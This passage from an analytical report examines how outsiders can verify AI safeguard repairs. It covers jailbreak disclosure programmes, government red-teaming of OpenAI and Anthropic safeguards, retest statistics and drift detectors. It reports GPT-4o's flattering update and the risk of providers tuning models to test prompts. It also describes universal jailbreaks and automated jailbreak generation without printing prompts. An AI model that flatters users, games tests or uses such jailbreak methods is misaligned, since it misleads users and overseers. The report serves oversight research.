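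### OpenAI's accounts

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains how OpenAI missed the fault in its flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote that the update had passed its usual automated tests, and that the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the positive numbers over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

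The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed this had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. This would also explain why the user comparison didn't catch the problem, since people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model well. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and to announce even subtle updates. Outsiders could observe the flattery and its decline after OpenAI withdrew the update, but they couldn't check the proposed cause without the training data and reward signals.

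In a second case, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, describes the update, which the company developed with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had decreased by 65–80%, depending on the topic. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated grading found 91% of the new model's replies acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version.

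This account is better than most because it gives both versions' scores on the same test. Such scores are uncertain, though, since the clinicians who graded replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI also said it would add tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and for mental-health emergencies that don't involve suicide, to its standard testing before release. It had evidently released earlier models without those tests.

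In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) notes that it updated the card on 24 April to add information about safeguards for the API. OpenAI doesn't say in the note whether the safeguards themselves changed that day or whether it was describing existing ones for the first time. Anthropic is clearer in its changelog for Fable 5, where it says that it changed both the hidden safeguard and its description.

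### Checkable facts and company claims

In each of these cases, outsiders could confirm that something had changed, but most of the evidence that the change was an improvement came from the company.

| Change | What an outsider could check | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden limits on AI development, June 2026 | The old and new wording, and whether flagged requests now produce a notice | How often the hidden limits applied, and that none remain |
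| Repair after Amazon's report, June 2026 | The dates of the suspension and return, and extra blocks on routine coding | The 99% block rate, CAISI's verdict and the comparison with other models |
| Biology update, August 2026 | Whether everyday health questions still trigger a fallback | The size of the reduction, and that harmful requests remain blocked |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Whether the model now searches source code for vulnerabilities | The 60% figure, the results on harmful requests and the review of possible breaks |
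| GPT-4o withdrawal, April 2025 | Flattering answers before and after, and the new system prompt | The internal tests, the testers' warnings and the cause |
| Mental-health update, October 2025 | Replies to sample conversations | The 65–80% reduction and the grading behind it |

Visible fallbacks make some of these checks fairly easy. Someone who had tested Fable 5 with 200 ordinary biology questions in July and counted 100 fallbacks could have repeated the questions after 7 August and expected about 15 fallbacks. Anyone who starts now has no baseline, because users can't choose the old classifier.

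## Outside researchers: reporting faults and retesting fixes

Researchers outside a company can also find a fault, report it, and repeat the attack once the company has changed the safeguard. This second test is better evidence of a repair than the company's account, because an independent researcher who knows the fault has checked whether it is gone. But the company has to accept the report, allow the second test and let the researcher publish the result.

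### Where to report a jailbreak

Software companies commonly handle reports from outsiders in one of two ways. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports and gives researchers some protection from legal action. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such programmes at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 40% ran a bounty programme and 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment. Another 8% offered only an email address or something similar, and 36% had no public channel.

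Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI faults in their policies. The researchers counted how often companies treated each kind of fault as within the scope of their programmes:

| Kind of fault | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe answers | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
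| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 17% |

The sample comes from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner, so it includes many companies that build applications on other companies' models. Companies that provide models did better. Only 8% had no channel, although slightly fewer than half mentioned AI faults.

The largest developers also differ in whether they accept jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in August, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Both writers look for jailbreaks, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

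Google says it excludes such problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiments on rapid response support this claim for filters, but retraining a model to refuse takes longer. Even so, a slow fix is a poor reason to turn away a report, because the company can't start the fix without it.

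Google instead relies on feedback tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. The button gave no acknowledgement, and the form came with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither tool let them describe a method that works across many questions, which a developer would need in a report of a universal jailbreak.

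xAI's bounty programme directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one of them a redacted set of clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Staff at xAI could still have read his message and changed a filter without telling him. He and Gleave don't report a later test, so their account is evidence of poor communication but doesn't show whether xAI fixed the fault. It also covers only one report to one company. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier case, in which Boucher and colleagues told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the weakness at the time.

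Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to this silence, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars have described this incentive to stay silent, but there is no direct evidence that it explains xAI's behaviour.

### Secrecy before and after a fix

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

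The case for secrecy until a fix exists is strong. Anyone who reads about a working universal jailbreak can use it until the company blocks it, and the same technique may work on other companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object to secrecy that has no end date and prevents researchers from warning anyone else. In conventional software security, a researcher typically agrees to an embargo of a few months and may privately inform other affected parties in the meantime. The deadline puts pressure on the company to repair the fault, which it could otherwise leave unrepaired and secret indefinitely.

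They would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the fault is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They would also exempt from confidentiality any reports to governments and to other developers whose models have the same weakness.

Anthropic already uses more open terms for cybersecurity. Anyone may report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that Anthropic chose these terms because of the government's export-control order, not because the two programmes differ in risk. They may be right, but a weapons jailbreak that still works on another company's model could do exceptional harm. That would justify a longer embargo,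 though not forbidding a researcher to state that a company had repaired a fault.

The permanent NDAs also distort the public evidence about repairs. A researcher who reported a jailbreak and saw it stop working is ideally placed to confirm the repair, but needs the company's permission to do so publicly. The company could give permission when a repair went well and refuse it when one took months. The published reports would then make its repairs look better than they are, even if every report were true.

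### Disputes over severity

The company also decides how serious each report is. Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at most of the large developers, but he and Barton-Cooper describe its experience as uneven. They say developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for updating safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Trajectory Labs and Anthropic had a dispute of this kind over 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1, and no outsider could settle it.

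Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert in the field to apply them. A researcher could then appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off on the decision and the company would count it in its published statistics. They support Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks as a start.

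The two writers would gain from some of their proposals, such as paid, year-round bounty programmes. This is a reason to check their descriptions of the terms against the programmes' own pages, but it doesn't weaken the argument about deadlines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also consider bounty programmes for safeguards potentially useful.

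### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four companies. At present she has to find four channels, if they exist, and an NDA with the first company may leave it unclear whether she can tell the other three. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would work as follows:

1. It accepts reports all year from users and researchers whose identity it has checked.
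2. It grades each report by a common scale, with help from outside specialists when an answer appears to be dangerous.
3. It informs all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo that leaves reasonable time for a fix.
4. After the embargo, it helps the researcher publish, pays a bounty from a fund to which the developers contribute, and releases statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks and the time to fix for each model.

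The last step would be particularly useful to outsiders, who now depend on companies to tell them how long repairs take. A clearing house would know when it had sent the report, but it would have to retest the system to know when the repair was complete. Otherwise, it would be publishing the date on which the company claimed to have finished. It would also need very good security, because it would hold working jailbreaks for every major model.

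The proposal copies the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which since 1988 has received reports of vulnerabilities in ordinary software, coordinated fixes among the affected companies and published advisories. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that researchers had also suggested a Disclosure Coordination Center for AI.

On 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool. A reporter answers a few simple questions, and the tool is meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. The paper *FLARE-AI* explains that the tool's designers first studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that each system required different information and that the recipients rarely shared reports with each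 other.

The plan is to connect FLARE-AI to CERT/CC's existing process. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a member of the project explains that CERT/CC could then issue public notes about AI flaws and give them CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities. These numbers would let outsiders follow a fault from report to repair. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions of a product, but a model's name doesn't identify its safeguards, so an entry for a jailbreak would also need to list the dates and surfaces affected.

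Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but at launch its makers called it a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. The tool also can't make a developer respond, so in its present form it would probably not have helped with the report to xAI.

### Repeated tests by the US and UK institutes

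Two government bodies, UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, have had much better access than independent researchers. They work with developers under voluntary agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of this work in September 2025. CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5.

An ordinary user who sees a refusal can't tell which safeguard caused it. Someone who can switch safeguards off one at a time, or watch a classifier's score change, can find the weak one much faster. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe similar access:

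| | OpenAI, for UK AISI's biology tests | Anthropic, for both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with fewer safeguards | Variants without certain guardrails | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Guidance on biological misuse | Design details, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports and content rules |
| Signals during the test | The written reasoning of the monitoring models | Classifier scores |

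OpenAI also exempted the testers from account bans. Otherwise, UK AISI might have lost its accounts before it finished developing an attack.

The work on OpenAI's biology safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's configuration, fixed how it enforced its rules on accounts, and trained its classifiers further. OpenAI also kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks and tested its improved monitoring against them.

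According to OpenAI, the institute thinks the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many warnings while developing it. OpenAI infers that it would probably notice and ban real attackers before they finished developing a jailbreak. This is plausible, but the tests didn't check it directly because bans were switched off.

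CAISI found a different kind of fault in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for the user. CAISI's experts combined two ordinary security flaws with an attack on the AI system. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report. Companies seldom publish how long a fix took, and this one was quick, perhaps because part of the fault was in conventional software. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI repeated the attack after the fix.

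Anthropic let the institutes test several versions of its constitutional classifiers before and after release, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. It individually patched some of the weaknesses they found, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A company that only keeps a list of blocked prompts can't make that kind of repair, so the restructuring is good evidence that Anthropic looked for causes.

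The governments confirm that this work took place but add little about the results. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, then refers readers to the companies' posts. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and refers to the same posts. Outsiders therefore know that testers and developers went through several cycles, but they don't have the success rates for each cycle.

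### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

UK AISI also tested the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but "a configuration issue in the version provided" prevented the institute from verifying the final configuration.

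So the public knows about a specific fault and that OpenAI responded, but has no independent result showing whether the fix worked. The updates may have worked perfectly, or they may have blocked only the prompts in the institute's report. OpenAI released the model without that check and disclosed this.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, a news report that relied on the institute's own publication, places the configuration problem in the "deployed version". If that is right, users may have received faulty safeguards. OpenAI's wording suggests that only the testers' copy was faulty. OpenAI's account is more likely, since it supplied that copy and ought to know, but the company could have settled the matter by stating what users received.

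OpenAI also writes in the system card that its final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". Those campaigns were separate tests by other outside experts, so the statement doesn't cover the institute's jailbreak.

UK AISI may have completed the check later without announcing it. None of the posts listed on its blog up to late October 2026 has a title about a retest of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

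### What happened with GPT-5.6

OpenAI released the next family of models, GPT-5.6, on 9 July 2026. This time the company and UK AISI went through several rounds of testing and repair. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, including some that allowed long tasks such as developing exploits. The testers often needed only hours to find them, and the jailbroken model seemed as capable as before on public tests of offensive cybersecurity. By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the institute had reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

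OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated all the findings from four private testing organisations, which had access from 3 June. It says only that it worked on mitigating UK AISI's jailbreaks. The difference in wording may be accidental, but it leaves open whether UK AISI confirmed each fix.

These results are fairly good evidence that OpenAI keeps finding and repairing faults with outside help, because the process continued from GPT-5 through GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and the company published unfavorable results. They are poor evidence that the repaired system resists skilled attackers. The testers had information that real attackers lack, so an outsider would probably need more than a few hours. But many attackers can work on a released model at once, and they don't have to stop when a testing contract ends.

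OpenAI also reports how one attack performed before and after a fix. Its automated search, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours, found a universal jailbreak that let the model complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards switched on. After further changes to the safeguards, the model completed 0% with the same jailbreak. With blocking switched off, it completed 83%, about the same as without any jailbreak, so the jailbreak hadn't simply made the model worse at the tasks. The comparison is well designed, but OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of tasks, and zero successes in a few tasks would be much weaker evidence than zero in many.

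### How many attempts a retest needs

A retest can use the same calculation as a fixed-size leakage test, counting successful attacks instead of changed decisions. If a repaired safeguard still let 1% of attempts through, it would have just under a 5% chance of blocking 299 independent attempts in a row (0.99^299 is 0.0495). A tester who sees no successes in 299 such attempts can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 1%.

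| Claim about the attack's success rate | Attempts needed, with no successes |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

After n attempts without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. If OpenAI ran its attack on 100 tasks, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. With 1,000 tasks, the limit would be about 0.3%.

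A small retest can easily miss that a fix failed completely. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the update and the update did nothing, there would still be a 12% chance that 20 attempts all failed. A researcher who tried such an attack five times without success would have almost no evidence that it had been fixed. Five failures would be strong evidence if the attack had previously worked nearly every time.

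One success during the retest doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. To show that the rate is below 1% while allowing for one success, the tester needs 473 attempts. The tester has to choose that number beforehand, as with the leakage test.

The same arithmetic applies to attackers, who can also try again. If 1% of attempts succeed, someone who needs a single answer has a 95% chance of getting it within 299 attempts. Someone who needs 30 answers would make about 3,000 attempts on average, and the system would block most of them, which gives monitoring many chances to spot the account. Whether a 1% rate is acceptable therefore depends on the potential harm and on how quickly the company closes suspicious accounts.

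Real attempts are often not independent. Sending the same prompt 299 times may produce nearly the same answer each time, so a tester should use many different harmful questions. The tester's account can also affect the result, because OpenAI may apply stricter safeguards to accounts it considers risky. Every attempt from a flagged account might fail even though the old attack still works for everyone else. Using a fresh account might get the tester banned, since trying to produce harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. A good retest therefore usually requires the developer's cooperation, including an account with the ordinary safeguards that is exempt from bans.

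### Variants of the old attack

Even 299 blocked attempts are evidence only about the attack the tester used, and the developer may have trained a classifier on those prompts. After the best repair in RapidResponseBench, about 6.4% of the altered attacks that had worked before still got through. A company that tested such a repair only on the original prompt could easily see every attempt blocked. With fifty attempts using altered versions, it would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one get through.

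A tester can therefore write a set of variants before the repair and hide them from the developer. This is clearly better than repeating the old prompt, but the percentage still applies only to the variants in the set. Nobody can draw a random sample from all the variants that attackers might invent. Attackers also don't choose at random, because they learn from each failure. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

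The remaining option is to let skilled people attack the repaired system freely and record how long they take to break it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies says the team broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. A second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The team had still broken every model it tried to test. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate work on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition.

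He also found that protection was very uneven. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful categories took about 10 minutes. Someone who retested only the biology safeguards would learn little about the rest of that system.

Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and it is especially hard to compare before and after a repair. A team that has already broken the old version knows the system, so it may break the new version faster even if the safeguards are better. Its tools also improve. In February 2026, for example, UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The fairest comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same tools and the same number of hours, with one attacking the old version and the other the new one. Only the developer can make this possible,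 because it has to keep the old safeguards running for the test after replacing them for everyone else.

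## Detecting changes by querying the model

A proper retest usually needs the developer's help, but anyone with an ordinary account can run a simpler check by sending a model the same prompts at intervals and comparing the answers. The tester doesn't need to know of a particular fault, and may notice changes that the company never announced or didn't intend.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, answered the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

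The paper's own figures largely support critics who said it had measured GPT-4's habits, not its abilities, although many people took the results as proof that the model was getting worse. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the testing website couldn't run the result. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. The formatting change was still a problem for any business that fed GPT-4's code straight into other software. On the number task, the June version labeled almost every number composite and scored about 50%, because half the numbers were prime. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, despite being prompted to do so.

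The study also included 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers asked each question both on its own and with a popular public jailbreak, then labelled the responses by hand.

| Questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
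| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. That is plausible, but the share of opinion-survey questions GPT-4 answered also fell from 98% in March to 22% in June, so part of the improvement may have come from a general tendency to decline questions. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 answers could be due to chance.

The two versions had separate names, so the study compared known snapshots rather than detecting a silent update. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt to record ChatGPT's answers continuously, with daily and monthly collection. By design, it covers how the answers changed but not why.

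### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a tester sends a model 400 fixed harmful prompts every month. In the first month it answers 40 of them harmfully (10%), and in the next month 20 (5%). Over both months the rate is 7.5%, so the standard test gives

z = (0.10 − 0.05) / √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.7

If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 0.7% of comparisons. The model's behaviour has therefore probably changed, though the size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 8.6 percentage points.

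This calculation assumes the answers are independent. If the 400 prompts are 40 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the tester has effectively compared 4 out of 40 with 2 out of 40. Then z is only about 0.85, and chance would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time.

Using the same prompts in both months also makes the answers dependent, but here the tester can use the dependence to advantage by counting only the prompts whose result changed. If 25 went from harmful to safe and 5 went from safe to harmful, z is (25 − 5)/√(25 + 5), or about 3.7.

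Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Even if the model never changes, twelve independent comparisons have about an 8% chance of producing at least one gap as large as the original. If the tester also splits each comparison into ten categories of harm, the chance rises to more than half. The tester should also grade old and new answers with the same grader, because a change in the grader can look like a change in the model.

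### Comparing whole answers

Counting harmful answers can miss other kinds of change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more general test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. One set comes from the service being tested and the other from a reference, which can be the published weights of an open model or the same service at an earlier date.

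The test lines up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match:

distance = average match within set 1 + average match within set 2 − 2 × average match between the sets

If the service hasn't changed, answers from different sets match about as well as answers from the same set, so the distance is close to zero. To learn how large a distance can arise by chance, the tester can repeatedly mix the two sets, split them again at random, and recalculate the distance.

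In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across changes such as quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical mark in the text). The Wikipedia answers alone were also enough to detect that a model had been further trained on computer code, which fits the evidence that narrow updates affect unrelated behaviour.

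The researchers tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, 11 of the services gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The paper discloses his role. The code is public, so others can repeat the test.

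Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they can't run a reference copy themselves. They need answers saved before the change, unless the official service can provide a current reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of such models, using the official service as the reference. The prompts included two collections of harmful requests. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts and answers.

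### Cheaper detectors

Model Equality Testing is cheap for a single audit but expensive for hourly monitoring. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the test to the one-letter prompt "x" and a one-token answer. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each of the top candidates for that token. These contain much more information than the token itself. Because batching makes them fluctuate, the method compares averages over ten requests from each period.

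Many APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a detector that needs only the text. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are practically tied, so an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie. To find such prompts, the researchers send many random one-token prompts three times each and keep those whose answers differ. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then later compare them with three new answers to each.

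| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text | Log probabilities, available from 23% of services checked | Text; suitable prompts found for about three quarters of services |
| New answers per check | About 250, of up to 50 tokens | 10, of one token | 15, of one token |
| Detection score (AUC) | 0.67 | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Hourly checks for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |

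AUC is the chance that a detector gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests used deliberately small changes to open models. The B3IT experiment covered more models and a wider range of changes, so its score isn't exactly comparable with the other two. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary further training, but small LoRA updates were harder to detect because they alter the weights much less.

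The AUC doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the tester sets the threshold. That choice is important for frequent checks, because a 1% rate would produce about 88 false alarms a year for one service checked every hour. With B3IT, an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens will give the same one in all three answers 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), which looks as if the tie had broken. With ten answers, this falls to 0.2%. When monitoring real services, the researchers kept to three answers per prompt but averaged over the prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

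The log-probability method also used a strict threshold, counting a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the service's usual variation and large in absolute terms. Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 services, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, slightly less than one per service per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI services. B3IT found 8 lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days.

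Nobody knows how many of these 45 alarms were correct. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the B3IT findings, because it records that the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a larger one. Chauvin and colleagues also asked some providers about suspected changes found by tracking log probabilities. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

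These detectors would miss many changes to safeguards. A safety classifier wouldn't block the letter "x", so a developer could rebuild its biology filter without affecting the answer. The detectors would probably have missed Anthropic's August update to Fable 5. New hardware could also set off an alarm without any change in safety. A tester could run a cheap detector every hour and send the harmful prompts whenever it raises an alarm, but would also need to send them on a regular schedule to catch changes to filters.

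### Finding the cause

A drop from 40 harmful answers to 20 could come from new weights, hidden instructions, filters or routing, and the developer may not have intended it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts three times, and the company blamed two of the changes on rogue employees and one on a bad update. That year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic also made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If they had affected requests at random, a tester sending three requests at that point would have had a 59% chance of seeing none of the faults.

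A tester can often narrow down what changed. If the model gives fewer harmful answers but a sensitive detector finds no change in its harmless ones, a filter is a more likely explanation than new weights. If answers from an alias change but answers from the snapshot it used to point to don't, the developer has probably moved the alias. Sending the prompts through several accounts, and through both the app and the API, helps distinguish a general change from one that affects a single account or interface. Even a tester who correctly identifies a new filter can't tell from the answers who approved it or which fault it was meant to fix.

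The developer might also have tuned the system to the test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may do well on a reference set while their behaviour drifts on other prompts, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted testers a private set. In the invented example, the tester could have sent a second, unpublished set of 400 prompts in both months. If harmful answers halved on the published set but stayed near 40 on the private set, tuning would be a likely explanation. The private set isn't completely secret, though, because the developer receives every prompt the tester sends.

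A provider could also recognise monitoring requests and keep its answers to them constant. Chauvin and colleagues think this would be risky, because being caught would hurt a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Access rules can also prevent monitoring. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI stopped accepting output limits below 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models. This blocked one-token checks there, though not on OpenAI's own API. Some providers' terms of service also restrict benchmarking.

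One response is to leave the explanation to the developer. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider be required to update its documentation whenever its model's answers to a large set of prompts drift past a calibrated threshold. An outsider would then only need to show that the model's behaviour had changed, which is what these tests do best.

### Whether safety improves over time

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals and is the closest thing to regular public monitoring of safeguards. Every two weeks, it prompts models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Because the text is encyclopedic, most refusals are probably false positives. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1, as OpenAI had announced. The system also detected unannounced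 changes. GPT-4.1 refused much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on the subject. Timing alone can't establish why refusals changed, and Dai and colleagues treat these coincidences as leads for further investigation.

Most other studies from 2025 and 2026 compare successive named models. Newer models often do better, but the studies don't show a steady rise in safety. *Phare* (2025) found that newer Llama and DeepSeek models handled potentially harmful requests better than older ones of similar size. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models and found fewer violations in more recent ones (rank correlation −0.61). Claude and GPT models improved consistently, while the trend was weaker or uneven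 for Gemini and Qwen. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found less sycophancy in Gemini 3.0 than in Gemini 2.5, and the larger Pro models improved more than the smaller Flash models.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both more than sampling error could easily explain. GPT models improved steadily on the robot test but got worse on this one, so a claim that a new version is "safer" means little without the name of the test.

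Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found that automated attacks on Google's open models succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. He ran the attacks only three times per model. With so few runs, even a perfect separation between two models' results has a p-value of 0.10, so he treats the rise and fall as suggestive rather than firmly established. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Counting only harmful answers lowered all the rates but left Gemma 3 the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least.

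Without fixed prompts, such comparisons are much harder to interpret. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) graded real conversations from four countries and found that the share rated high-risk rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. In Brazil, it rose from 6.2% to 34.6%. But the conversations with newer models also took place later, when people may have been bringing ChatGPT more serious health problems. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period.

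## Surveys of what developers publish about updates

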